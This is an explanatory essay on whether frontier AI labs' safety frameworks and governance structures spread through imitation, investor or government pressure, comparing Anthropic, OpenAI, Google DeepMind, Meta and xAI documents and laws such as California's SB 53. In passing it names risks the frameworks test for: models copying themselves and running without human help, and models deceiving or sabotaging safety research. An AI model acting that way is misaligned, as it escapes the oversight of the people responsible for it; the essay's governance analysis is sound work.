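# Do governance structures spread between frontier AI labs through imitation?

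## Why organizations come to resemble one another, and which lab structures are in question

A frontier AI lab is a company that builds AI models at or near the most capable level. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). A lab's governance structures are the lasting arrangements that decide who controls the company and what limits it. These labs have become alike in that all five have published a safety framework, a policy that names the dangerous capabilities the company tests its models for and the safeguards that follow if a model has them. They still differ a great deal in who owns them and who picks their directors.

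METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea of the framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. In May 2024, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to write one, and four more joined them later. METR's comparison of the frameworks, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), lists twelve companies that had one by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

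The eleven companies that published frameworks after Anthropic may have imitated it, but the dates fit other explanations about as well. METR's idea was available to any company. Governments had asked for frameworks at Seoul, and by the end of 2025 the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and a California law, Senate Bill 53, both called for much of what the frameworks contain. At least eight of the twenty companies that made the Seoul promise had still not published anything that METR counted, so a leader's example and a public pledge were together not enough to persuade every company.

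### Three pressures, and competition

Sociologists have argued for decades about why organizations come to resemble one another. The best-known answer comes from DiMaggio and Powell's 1983 article *The Iron Cage Revisited*, which starts from the paradox that people who act rationally to change their organizations make them more and more similar. Max Weber, whose "iron cage" the title borrows, had attributed the spread of bureaucracy largely to market competition. DiMaggio and Powell thought the state and the professions had since become the main drivers. They called this process institutional isomorphism, in which organizations in the same field grow alike for reasons other than efficiency.

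A field, in their sense, is wider than an industry. It includes the organizations that make similar products and their main suppliers, customers and regulators, and it forms as these organizations interact more often and develop coalitions and a hierarchy. The field of frontier AI would therefore include chip makers, investors, government agencies and evaluators such as METR. Any of them might be the source of a structure that two labs share.

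Coercive pressure comes from law, government and anyone else on whom an organization depends, such as a large buyer that accepts only certified suppliers. *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* (Boxenbaum and Jonsson, 2017) gives an example from American employment law, drawn from a 1992 study by Lauren Edelman. Equal-employment laws led organizations to change their formal structure first and their practice afterwards. The organizations also had a good deal of influence over what counted as compliance, so the state was not simply dictating to them.

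Mimetic pressure is pressure to copy others when nobody knows what works. After New York adopted "zero tolerance" policing in the 1990s, other American cities took it up, although no one could establish that the policy had caused crime to fall. Beckert uses this case in *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited* (2010) to distinguish copying out of disorientation from copying out of conviction. He adds that imitation protects the imitator, because an official whose copied policy fails can point out that others in the same position would have done the same.

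Normative pressure works through shared training, professional circles and people who change jobs. Beckert's example is German competition law. Until 1945, cartels organized much of German industry. The American occupiers then sponsored training and visits to the United States for the Freiburg School, a small group of economists who already opposed cartels. They also helped these economists into positions where they could draft the law that Germany passed in 1957. A professional community grew up around that law and later brought the model to the European level. The example is useful partly because it also involved coercion, since an occupying army backed the economists.

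Under competitive selection, by contrast, a structure spreads because it works better, and firms without it lose ground or close. DiMaggio and Powell deliberately left competition out because they wanted an alternative to it. Beckert puts it back, and expects it to make firms alike mainly where they sell near-identical goods and compete on cost. If selection explained the spread of safety frameworks, labs with a framework would win more customers, keep better staff or have fewer costly accidents than labs without one. Under isomorphism, a lab without a framework would lose legitimacy, the general belief that it is a proper sort of company, even if its models were just as safe and sold just as well.

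Researchers have studied imitation far more than the other two pressures, though not necessarily because it matters most. Boxenbaum and Jonsson discuss other reasons, including that explanations in terms of power were out of fashion among North American social scientists and that imitation is easier to study with the quantitative methods many of them prefer. This matters when asking whether AI labs copy one another, because a list of adopters in date order will look like imitation almost regardless of why each one adopted.

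### Resemblance on paper, and pressures that push apart

Organizations in the same industry can share a formal structure, with the same departments and rules, and still vary widely in what they do. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, called this decoupling. An organization adopts a structure formally because outsiders expect it, but leaves its practice unchanged, often because the structure conflicts with getting the work done or with another structure that outsiders also expect. The signs they list are vague goals, neglected implementation and inspection that has become ceremonial. "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients," they wrote, and schools avoid measuring achievement too closely. They did not regard this as fraud. Staff may be doing their honest best, and outsiders such as accrediting agencies and boards of trustees often prefer to take the formal structure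 on trust.

Beckert objects to the theory itself, arguing that each of the pressures can also drive organizations apart. A powerful actor may not want others to resemble it, as when colonial governments denied their subjects the political rights of the home country. A model that looks legitimate to one group can seem like an intrusion to another, which may reject it to assert its identity. Competition often pushes firms into separate niches. Existing structures are also hard to change, because they give power to people who then have reason to keep them, and because a new part has to fit the parts already there. His conditions for convergence are strong outside powers, a model that most parties accept, shared ways of thinking among the people who design institutions, and direct competition in undifferentiated markets. He admits that these conditions are still rather vague, but they are enough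 to rule out treating any similarity between two labs as evidence of pressure and any difference as noise.

### Four layers of lab governance

The question has to be asked separately for four layers of a lab's governance: its charter, ownership form, board design and safety framework. The charter is the legal document that creates the company and states its purpose. Some charters make the company a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Ownership form means who holds the shares and the votes. Board design covers who chooses the directors and to whom they answer. The safety framework is the only layer that management can usually write and revise without changing who owns or controls the company.

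The table outlines each lab's charter, ownership and board. The last column gives the lab's framework as METR listed it in December 2025, before any 2026 revisions, and how many of METR's nine common elements it contained.

| Lab | Charter | Ownership form | Board design | Safety framework (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation | Founders, staff and outside investors | A separate trust elects most directors | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2: nine elements |
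| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation | A nonprofit foundation, Microsoft, staff and other investors | The foundation appoints the directors | Preparedness Framework 2: nine |
| Google DeepMind | Ordinary company | Alphabet owns it | Alphabet's board has the last word | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0: nine |
| Meta | Ordinary company | Stock-market investors, with most votes held by Mark Zuckerberg | Shareholders elect directors, so Zuckerberg's votes decide | Frontier AI Framework: nine |
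| SpaceXAI | Ordinary company | Part of SpaceX, which Elon Musk controls | SpaceX's board has the last word | Risk Management Framework: six |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, and they fill their boards in different ways. Four of the five labs match in the last column. Beckert's point about fit suggests one reason, though this is an inference and he did not write about AI. A company can adopt a safety framework under almost any corporate structure. A trust can elect directors only if the shareholders agree to give up that power, and a company with a controlling owner has little reason to ask for this.

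The last column also needs care, because how similar organizations look depends on what is measured. Boxenbaum and Jonsson complain that after three decades researchers had not settled in what respect organizations become similar. They cite a study of British public bodies by Rachel Ashworth and colleagues, who found the bodies very alike in their compliance with outside pressure but much less so in their convergence on a common practice. Counting the twelve companies that have a framework is a measure of compliance. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows more variety inside the documents. All twelve companies describe safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a way to update the policy. Nine set capability thresholds, levels of model ability that trigger stronger safeguards. Eight state conditions under which they would stop developing a model, and seven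 commit to testing that does not underestimate what the model can do. xAI's document lacks three elements: that testing commitment, a schedule for evaluations and the conditions for halting development. Cohere's framework deals with malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs, while most of the others put biological weapons and cyberattacks first.

### What each explanation predicts

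None of these sociologists was writing about AI labs, so the predictions that follow are inferences from their theories. The five explanations to compare are copying, government pressure, investor pressure, the movement of people, and resemblance only on paper.

These explanations differ first in which companies they predict will adopt a structure. Organizations tend to imitate peers they regard as successful or prestigious, so copying should start among the companies that watch the first mover most closely, whatever their country. Government pressure should make companies in the same jurisdiction alike. Investor pressure, which is also coercive because labs depend on capital, should make labs with the same backers alike. If rules spread through people who move between labs, a lab's hiring record should predict its policies better than its nationality or shareholders do. In practice, these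 explanations can be hard to separate. Boxenbaum and Jonsson describe a study by Mary Still and David Strang of an elite bank that set out to learn from other firms. The bank chose to imitate both prestigious firms and firms from which it had recruited executives.

Copying should produce a few adoptions at first and then more, as each new adopter makes the practice look more normal, while coercion should cluster adoptions around summits and legal deadlines. A company that sees a law coming and moves early is hard to classify, because from outside this looks exactly like voluntary imitation. Timing may also be a sign of sincerity. In the 1990s James Westphal and Edward Zajac found that firms that were late to adopt long-term pay plans for their chief executives were less likely than early adopters to put the plans into effect. If labs behave like those firms, the frameworks that appeared in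 2025 should be less fully put into practice than those of 2023 and 2024. The evidence on motive is less clear-cut, because a later study by Mark Kennedy and Peer Fiss found that early and late adopters alike sought both efficiency and legitimacy.

Direct copying should show in a document's wording. A lab that worked from Anthropic's text should reproduce some of its particular terms and its order of topics, including choices that two labs would be unlikely to make independently. A lab that wrote for a regulator should use the regulator's categories. If the common source was a professional circle, the documents should share a structure and concepts that belong to no single company. Under decoupling, they should share headings but have vague language underneath, particularly about who must do what and when. A lab may also have copied from a company other than the first mover. Amazon's term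 "Critical Capability Thresholds" is closer to Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels" than to Anthropic's "Capability Thresholds", although a phrase that short proves little.

The explanations differ most in what they predict when the first mover changes its mind. If followers adopted a framework because they were unsure and the leader seemed to know, the leader's retreat removes their reason, and they should loosen their own commitments soon after. But once a dozen companies have a framework, a follower may be copying the group, and one company's retreat matters less. Under normative pressure, the framework should survive the leader's retreat for as long as a lab's own staff believe in it, and strain would show up as internal dissent and resignations. Labs that adopted a framework to satisfy investors would change course only after the investors changed their demands. With decoupling,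 a lab could quietly do less without revising its framework, or delete a commitment and carry on as before.

Structures adopted under government pressure should be the most stable, because a legal duty remains in force even if a competitor loses interest. California's law requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously ..." a framework, but lets the developer define the thresholds in it. A state can therefore ensure that every lab keeps a framework while the labs continue to imitate one another in deciding how strict it should be.

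## The case that labs copy the first mover

Anthropic hoped from the beginning that other labs would copy its safety framework, and it has since concluded that they did. When the company published its Responsible Scaling Policy on September 19, 2023, it wrote in the announcement that wide adoption might create a "race to the top", in which labs compete to solve safety problems because they must solve them to build the next model. It offered the text as "useful inspiration" to other companies. That autumn, in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its reply to a British government request, Anthropic wrote that it "would like to see all frontier developers adopt such policies". By version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), it had made being "exportable" one of the policy's three design aims, and it hoped the policy would serve as "a prototype for other companies".

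### How the 2023 policy worked

The policy consists of if-then commitments. If a model turns out to have a particular dangerous capability, the company must have particular safeguards in place before it goes any further. Anthropic (2023) limited these commitments to catastrophic risks, meaning harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it.

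Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. ASL-1 is for models that obviously pose no catastrophic risk, such as a chess program. Anthropic put its 2023 models at ASL-2. They could give some information about biological weapons, but too unreliably to be of practical use. A model reaches ASL-3 if it makes catastrophic misuse substantially more likely than search engines and textbooks already do, or if it shows early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic listed test tasks for the self-copying ability and set the threshold at a 50 percent success rate. It left ASL-4 undefined but promised to define it before training any ASL-3 model.

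Anthropic judged a model by its underlying ability, even if safety training made it refuse to help, because someone who stole the model could probably remove that training cheaply. It treated a model as ASL-3 if further work costing less than 1 percent of the original training cost would bring out the dangerous ability.

Each level has two sets of safeguards. Containment measures address the risks of merely possessing a powerful model, chiefly that someone will steal its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Deployment measures address the risks of people using it. Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic needed security strong enough that attackers without state backing would be unlikely to steal the weights. It could release the model only after world-class experts had tried and failed to get it to help cause a catastrophe.

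A model can become dangerous partway through training, so testing only the finished model would be too late. Anthropic promised to test every three months and whenever a model's effective compute had grown fourfold. Effective compute measures the computing power used to train a model, adjusted upwards for better training methods. Anthropic also wanted the tests to trigger while a model would still need about six times more effective compute to become truly dangerous. A model that narrowly passed one round could therefore reach four times its effective compute before the next and still be below the danger level. If a model triggered a test before the containment measures were ready, the company had to pause training.

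A Responsible Scaling Officer reported on all this every quarter to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the directors. Changes to the policy needed the board's approval, and the board had to consult the trust first. Anthropic also ruled out moving a model to a lower level on the grounds that other companies' models were just as dangerous.

Much of this was guesswork, as Anthropic admitted when it compared the scheme to "building the airplane while flying it". Labs had no scientific basis for choosing whether to test at every fourfold or every tenfold increase, or for deciding how good at biology a model has to be before it becomes a danger. DiMaggio and Powell expect organizations to copy one another in these conditions.

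### Who claims that the others followed

When it released version 3.0 of its policy on February 24, 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that the policy "did encourage other AI companies to adopt somewhat similar standards". It said that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted "broadly similar frameworks" within a few months, and that some companies had since built classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers about biological weapons, much as Anthropic had. Anthropic did not name the companies that built classifiers, but if its account is right, they copied a working safeguard as well as a document.

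Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had gone further in early 2025, saying at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* that within a few months "the other companies all followed suit". The dates don't really support this unless "all" means only OpenAI, which published its framework three months after Anthropic, and Google DeepMind, which published its own eight months after Anthropic. Most of the sixteen companies that went to Seoul in May 2024 had only promised to write one at that point.

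Anthropic benefits from this story. Amodei told it when asked whether the company's talk of putting its mission first was just marketing. The 2026 assessment came out on the day Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, when it had good reason to show that the old policy had achieved something. But Anthropic also conceded in the assessment that two other hopes had failed: the capability thresholds had not produced much agreement about the risks, and governments had moved slowly. A company that was only advertising would probably have left that out. The larger problem is that Anthropic's only evidence that it influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind is that their policies came later.

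GovAI, a research organization that studies how to govern AI, is a more independent source. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a post on its website, Williams and Freund write that "many companies modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's RSP". They are specialists who have read these documents closely, and the post is quite critical of Anthropic in places. But the claim is best treated as an informed opinion, because they give no examples or sources for it and use it mainly to support their worry that other companies will now weaken their own commitments.

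The most useful evidence comes from the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published on December 18, 2023. In it, OpenAI (2023) recognized other organizations for contributing, "for example, via publishing Responsible Scaling Policies", and encouraged the rest of the industry to do something similar. Anthropic was then the only lab with a policy of that name. OpenAI had no commercial reason to credit a rival, so this is fairly good evidence that its staff had Anthropic's policy in mind when they finished their own.

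The evidence that Anthropic's policy led OpenAI to write one is weaker. On October 26, five weeks after Anthropic published its policy, OpenAI (2023) said in an update for the British government's AI Safety Summit that it was already developing its own framework. It presented the work as part of keeping the voluntary safety commitments it had made in July, before Anthropic's policy existed. OpenAI may have reacted very quickly, or it may have already been working on the idea and borrowed details from Anthropic. Google DeepMind's timing raises a similar doubt, because its framework appeared the week before the Seoul summit, according to Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*.

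### The first three frameworks side by side

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the third of the early documents, is based on "Critical Capability Levels", points at which a model could pose severe risks unless the company addresses them. The essay *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious* counts seven levels and gives the testing schedule. The table compares the first versions, except for Google DeepMind's last entry, which comes from its 2026 edition.

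| | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | One safety level for the whole model | Four levels, from low to critical, in each risk category | Seven Critical Capability Levels, each within one domain |
| Risk domains | Misuse (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, cyber); autonomy and self-copying | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; model autonomy | Autonomy; biosecurity; cybersecurity; machine learning research |
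| Testing | Every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months | Every twofold increase in effective compute, or after a major breakthrough | Every sixfold increase in effective compute, and every three months of fine-tuning |
| Safeguards | A list for each level: containment before training, deployment measures before release | No release if risk is above "medium" after safeguards; no further development if above "high" | A range of security and deployment measures |
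| Who decides | The board approves changes after consulting the trust; an officer oversees compliance | The chief executive or a delegate decides; the board can overrule | An internal "governance function" (2026 edition) |

All three companies share the central idea of naming dangerous abilities in advance, testing for them at intervals during training, and tying safeguards to the results. They also worry about nearly the same things. Three labs writing safety policies independently in 2023 might not all have put biological weapons and self-copying models near the top and left out harms such as bias or fraud. OpenAI and Anthropic both stated that they dealt with such everyday harms elsewhere.

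OpenAI took a different approach to safeguards, though. Anthropic listed the measures that a dangerous model requires. OpenAI instead scored a model's risk before and after safeguards and set a limit on the second score, so a team could use any measures that kept the score under the limit. The commentary *On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework* also notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind graded individual capabilities, while Anthropic, the first mover, assessed the model more broadly.

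The labs differ most over who decides. Anthropic gave a role to its trust, a body no other lab has. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviewed the evidence and made recommendations, but the company's leaders appointed its members and could act without it. Only the board could reverse the leaders' decision. In Google's 2026 edition, the governance function can, for example, let a small, low-risk release go ahead without a full assessment. Judging from the documents, each company seems to have fitted the general scheme to its existing chain of command. This agrees with Beckert's point about fit and suggests that copying a framework does little to make the labs' boards more alike.

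### How far the pattern spread

METR's nine common elements give a rough measure of how much of the scheme later companies adopted. The elements are capability thresholds, security for model weights, safeguards on release, conditions for halting deployment, conditions for halting development, tests that bring out a model's full abilities, a testing schedule, accountability, and a way to update the policy. Anthropic's 2023 policy already had all nine. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Microsoft and G42, an Abu Dhabi company, also had all nine by December 2025, like every frontier lab except SpaceXAI. Amazon had eight, Magic seven, Naver and NVIDIA five each, and Cohere four.

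NVIDIA's and Cohere's frameworks differ most in substance from Anthropic's. Neither has capability thresholds, so neither adopts the if-then mechanism at the center of Anthropic's design. NVIDIA bases its risk categories on a model's capabilities, intended use and autonomy, and lists large-scale unlawful discrimination alongside cyberattacks and weapons. METR describes both frameworks as emphasizing risks in particular domains rather than only catastrophes.

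This could be evidence of imitation, because companies tend to copy the peers they watch most closely, and neither NVIDIA nor Cohere is in a close race with Anthropic to build the most capable model. But the same pattern could appear without any copying, since a company that doesn't expect its models to help anyone build a biological weapon has little use for a biological weapons threshold. METR's list also favors the early movers, because METR first drew up the comparison in August 2024 from the policies that existed then. A high score therefore means that a company's framework resembles the early ones in general, but it can't show which of them the company worked from.

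### Traces in the wording

The wording of the documents is better evidence, because two teams working separately might reach the same idea but would rarely express it in the same terms. Anthropic had divided risks into those from "active use" of a model and those from "merely possessing" one, and it called its protections against the latter "containment measures". Three months later, OpenAI's first framework divided safeguards into "containment measures", for risks related to "possession" of a model, and "deployment mitigations", for risks from "active use". "Containment" is not the obvious word for protecting a file from theft, so somebody at OpenAI had very likely read Anthropic's policy closely, unless both companies took the language from the evaluators at METR (then called ARC Evals), who advised Anthropic and were developing a general version of the scheme.

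Google DeepMind's testing schedule looks like an adaptation of Anthropic's. Like Anthropic's, it bases testing on increases in effective compute, also calls for a test every three months, and includes a "safety buffer" so that a model does not cross a threshold between tests. Only the numbers for compute differ. Anthropic tested at every fourfold increase and wanted a sixfold buffer, while Google DeepMind tested at every sixfold increase and wanted a buffer of at least sixfold. The three-month interval can't be derived from first principles, so its appearance in both documents is unlikely to be a coincidence.

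Magic, a small company that builds coding models, echoes Anthropic's wording most closely. In 2023, Anthropic introduced its list of dangers with "Our current understanding suggests at least two general sources of catastrophic risk". Magic introduced its own with "Our current understanding suggests at least four threat models of concern". The phrase is ordinary enough that this could be a coincidence, but both companies use it at the same point in the argument.

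Some later companies seem to have copied OpenAI instead. Microsoft rates a model's help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as low, medium, high or critical, the same four grades that OpenAI used in 2023, and defines them almost clause for clause as OpenAI did. At "medium", both companies describe a model that helps existing experts to make a known threat. At "high", the model helps an expert to make a new threat, or someone with some scientific training to make a known one. At "critical", both refer to a "highly dangerous novel threat" and add that people with little or no training could make a known one. This is the strongest case of shared wording among these frameworks, and Anthropic's 2023 policy contains nothing like it. Microsoft is also one of OpenAI's largest investors, so it may have got the wording through that partnership rather than by watching OpenAI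 from the outside.

Meta has also moved toward OpenAI's vocabulary. In its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta promises to publish a "preparedness report" when it releases a frontier model and a "model spec" that describes how the model should behave. OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework and publishes a document called the Model Spec. Meta announced in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (April 2026) that the Advanced AI Scaling Framework would build on and replace its original Frontier AI Framework. *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) cites a version 2.1 from October 2026 under another name, the "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework". Meta's own version 2 does not use that name, so the evidence for a second renaming is one entry in a reference list. Both titles contain the word "scaling", which Anthropic's policy made familiar, but every lab talks about scaling,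 so the shared word is very weak evidence of imitation.

Google is the most open about reading other labs' policies. The first footnote of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, links to Anthropic's page of updates to the Responsible Scaling Policy, to the separate framework Anthropic wrote to comply with California's law, and to OpenAI's account of its revised Preparedness Framework. The previous edition, version 3.0, linked to Anthropic's original policy announcement and did not mention the California framework. Someone at Google was evidently following Anthropic's publications.

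But the citation shows only that Google knew about Anthropic's policy, as anyone writing a safety framework by 2026 would have. The same footnote cites British government guidance, METR and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and Google attaches it to a sentence about the "broader conversation" on frameworks. A lab that was obeying a government or following expert advice might well cite its competitors too, if only to show that it was in line with the industry. Establishing that Anthropic's policy caused Google's would require evidence such as early drafts, or an account from the people who decided that Google should have a framework.

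### Copying in both directions

Anthropic has also moved toward its followers. In 2023 it gave each model a single safety level. By version 2.2 of its policy, it had separate capability thresholds for weapons and for automated AI research, and a model could cross one without needing every safeguard the other required. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had graded capabilities separately from the start. Google DeepMind was also the first of the three to treat machine learning research as a separate risk domain, which it did in its first framework. OpenAI had put it under autonomy, and Anthropic had mentioned it only in its early thoughts about ASL-4. By the end of 2025 all three had a category for it.

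Anthropic may have borrowed these ideas, or it may have reached the same conclusions as its own models improved. It wrote in version 2.2 that it chose its thresholds partly based on conversations with other companies through the Frontier Model Forum. Just after claiming that the others had followed Anthropic, Amodei added, "Sometimes they do something great and we follow them."

The labs have not copied everything. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind could read each other's documents but made their own decisions about persuasion. OpenAI counted it among its four risk categories in 2023 but had removed it by the end of 2025. Anthropic considered it but left it out because it thought the ability was too poorly understood, while Google DeepMind added a category for harmful manipulation.

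## The case that governments make the labs alike

OpenAI and Anthropic became more alike on persuasion after governments got involved. By July 2026, each had published a document that covers harmful manipulation, a subject OpenAI had dropped from its framework and Anthropic had decided to leave out. The most likely reason is a European code of practice. By then, governments had spent three years asking the labs for safety documents, at first without penalties and later under threat of fines.

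If government pressure explains why the labs' frameworks look alike, governments' requests should predate the frameworks, and the frameworks should use the regulators' categories. The table lists the main requests in chronological order.

| Request | What companies had to do | Which companies | By when | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Test models before release, protect model weights, report on capabilities and limits | Seven at first, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta | No deadline | None |
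| British request, autumn 2023 | Publish their safety policies | Leading developers, including the same four | Bletchley summit, November 2023 | None |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Publish a safety framework | Sixteen, later twenty | Paris summit, February 2025 | None |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Assess and reduce severe risks; the code adds a written framework | Developers of the most capable models on the EU market | August 2, 2025 | From August 2026, up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
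| California's SB 53 | Publish a framework and comply with it | Large frontier developers | January 1, 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same | The same | January 1, 2027 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |

### From requests to law

The White House commitments did not call for a safety framework and had no capability thresholds or rule about when to stop, so they can't explain the if-then design Anthropic published two months later. They may help explain why other labs were working on safety policies at all that autumn, since OpenAI presented its framework as a way of keeping the commitments.

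Before the summit at Bletchley Park, the British government drew up a list of nine practices that a company's policy might cover, and the labs used its headings. OpenAI titled a section "Model evaluations and red teaming", and Anthropic titled a page "Responsible Capability Scaling". OpenAI mostly used the headings to describe things it already did, such as having outside experts test GPT-4 before its release, paying people who report security flaws, and running a $1 million program of cybersecurity grants. Some of the list's wording also came from the labs. "Responsible capability scaling" adds a word to "responsible scaling", the term that METR and Anthropic were already using.

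At the Seoul summit, governments explicitly asked companies for a framework. The companies also promised to hold back any model whose risks they could not reduce to an acceptable level. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and other schemes by the Washington think tank CSIS, the text probably came out of negotiations with the companies in the weeks before the summit. Anthropic and OpenAI already had frameworks, and Google DeepMind had published its own days earlier, so the promise required little change from them. Meta and xAI promised first and wrote their documents later, as we would expect if they were responding to government pressure. But nobody could punish a company for breaking the promise. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, graded companies on how well they had kept it, and CSIS reports that Anthropic got a B-minus and the other leading labs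 got a C or worse.

The European Union gave the request legal backing. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents, and keep them secure. The act gives almost no detail on how to do this. A code of practice published in July 2025 supplies the detail, and the first commitment in its safety chapter is to adopt a "Safety and Security Framework". Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but they must obey the act either way. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused, so Meta must show in some other way that it meets the act's four requirements.

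METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template with sample language and gaps that companies can fill in. METR based it mainly on the European code and secondarily on its own list of what the labs' frameworks had in common, and waived its copyright so that anyone could use the text. Two companies that worked from this template would produce similar documents even if neither had read the other's.

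California's law is more specific about the document. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) places the main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. Section 22757.12 requires such a company to publish a framework describing its approach to ten matters, including thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risks of using its models internally. The company must review the framework every year and publish and justify any material change within 30 days. A company that breaks its own framework is breaking the law, though only the state's attorney general can sue.

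The first of the ten matters is how the company incorporates standards and "industry-consensus best practices". California therefore expects every large lab to pay attention to what the others do and to explain publicly how it has responded. Coercive and mimetic pressure are nearly impossible to separate here, because the state is encouraging the companies to imitate one another.

It isn't clear which labs the law covers. CSIS used public estimates of computing power and counted only three models above the law's computing threshold in May 2026, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. Anthropic, which doesn't publish such figures, prepared to comply before the law took effect.

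New York's RAISE Act came next. Section 1421, in the final text from the New York State Senate, opens with California's requirement word for word. New York went further by giving a new office inside the state's financial regulator the power to write more rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The office could eventually use that power to set labs' thresholds, which California's law leaves to the labs.

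### A second set of documents

On December 19, 2025, thirteen days before California's law took effect, Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic was the first major AI company to set out how it would comply with the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on May 28, 2026. Both companies kept their existing safety frameworks alongside the new documents.

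Anthropic announced that it would use the new framework to comply with California's law and other regulations, while its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and describe what the company thinks best practice should be. OpenAI (2026) made the same division, calling its Preparedness Framework the "foundation" and saying it includes practices beyond what the law requires. OpenAI may have borrowed this arrangement from Anthropic, which had announced it five months earlier. But the two companies also had the same legal reason to keep the documents separate.

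A dispute in February 2026 shows what that reason might be. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking California's law with its model GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026). The model had reached the "high" level for cybersecurity risk. The group argued that OpenAI's framework then called for extra safeguards against deception and sabotage of safety research by the model, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". Three months later, OpenAI named a different document as its official framework under California's law.

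A company that can be fined for breaking its own promises has good reason to keep the more ambitious ones out of the document that the state enforces. This is an inference, as OpenAI did not give this motive in its announcement. It is also unclear whether a court would accept the separation. The law broadly defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for dealing with catastrophic risks, so a voluntary policy might count as one too.

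The two compliance documents have very similar contents. Both now cover cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Both sort models into tiers by capability and describe how the company protects model weights and responds to incidents. The European code singles out the same four risks, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the code's names for them. Anthropic's document adds AI sabotage to loss of control.

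The labs' treatment of manipulation as a risk is the best evidence that their resemblance comes from government. Anthropic did not mention manipulation in its December 2025 summary of its compliance framework, but did in a July 2026 page on its voluntary commitments. At that point, the thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy still covered only chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The other two labs could have copied Google DeepMind, which already had a category called harmful manipulation, but a lab persuaded by Google's example would presumably have changed its voluntary policy. Since California's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't include manipulation, the European code is the best explanation.

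OpenAI has not done much with the new manipulation category. It defines three tiers, with examples, for each of the other risks but none for this one. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and argues that monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand. Where OpenAI already had a developed view, it has kept its older wording. Its top tier for weapons covers a model that could help an expert create a "highly dangerous novel threat vector", which is much the same language as in its 2023 framework.

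The definition of a catastrophe has changed more. In 2023 Anthropic set the threshold at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's compliance framework uses California's threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI notes that its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently, so a company can use one definition for the regulator and another internally.

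Governments have had much less influence on who runs the labs. California asks a company only to describe its "internal governance practices", and CSIS observes that many of the schemes it compared do not require a named senior person to oversee the framework. OpenAI has made the board of its Irish subsidiary responsible for overseeing these risks for European purposes, so regulation has affected one part of its board structure. The compliance frameworks have not changed each company's charter, its owners or how its directors are chosen.

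### Laws that copied the labs

However, the labs wrote frameworks before any law required one. California's legislators acknowledged in the findings at the start of SB 53 that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as an industry best practice, but wrote that a law was necessary because not all of them reported consistently.

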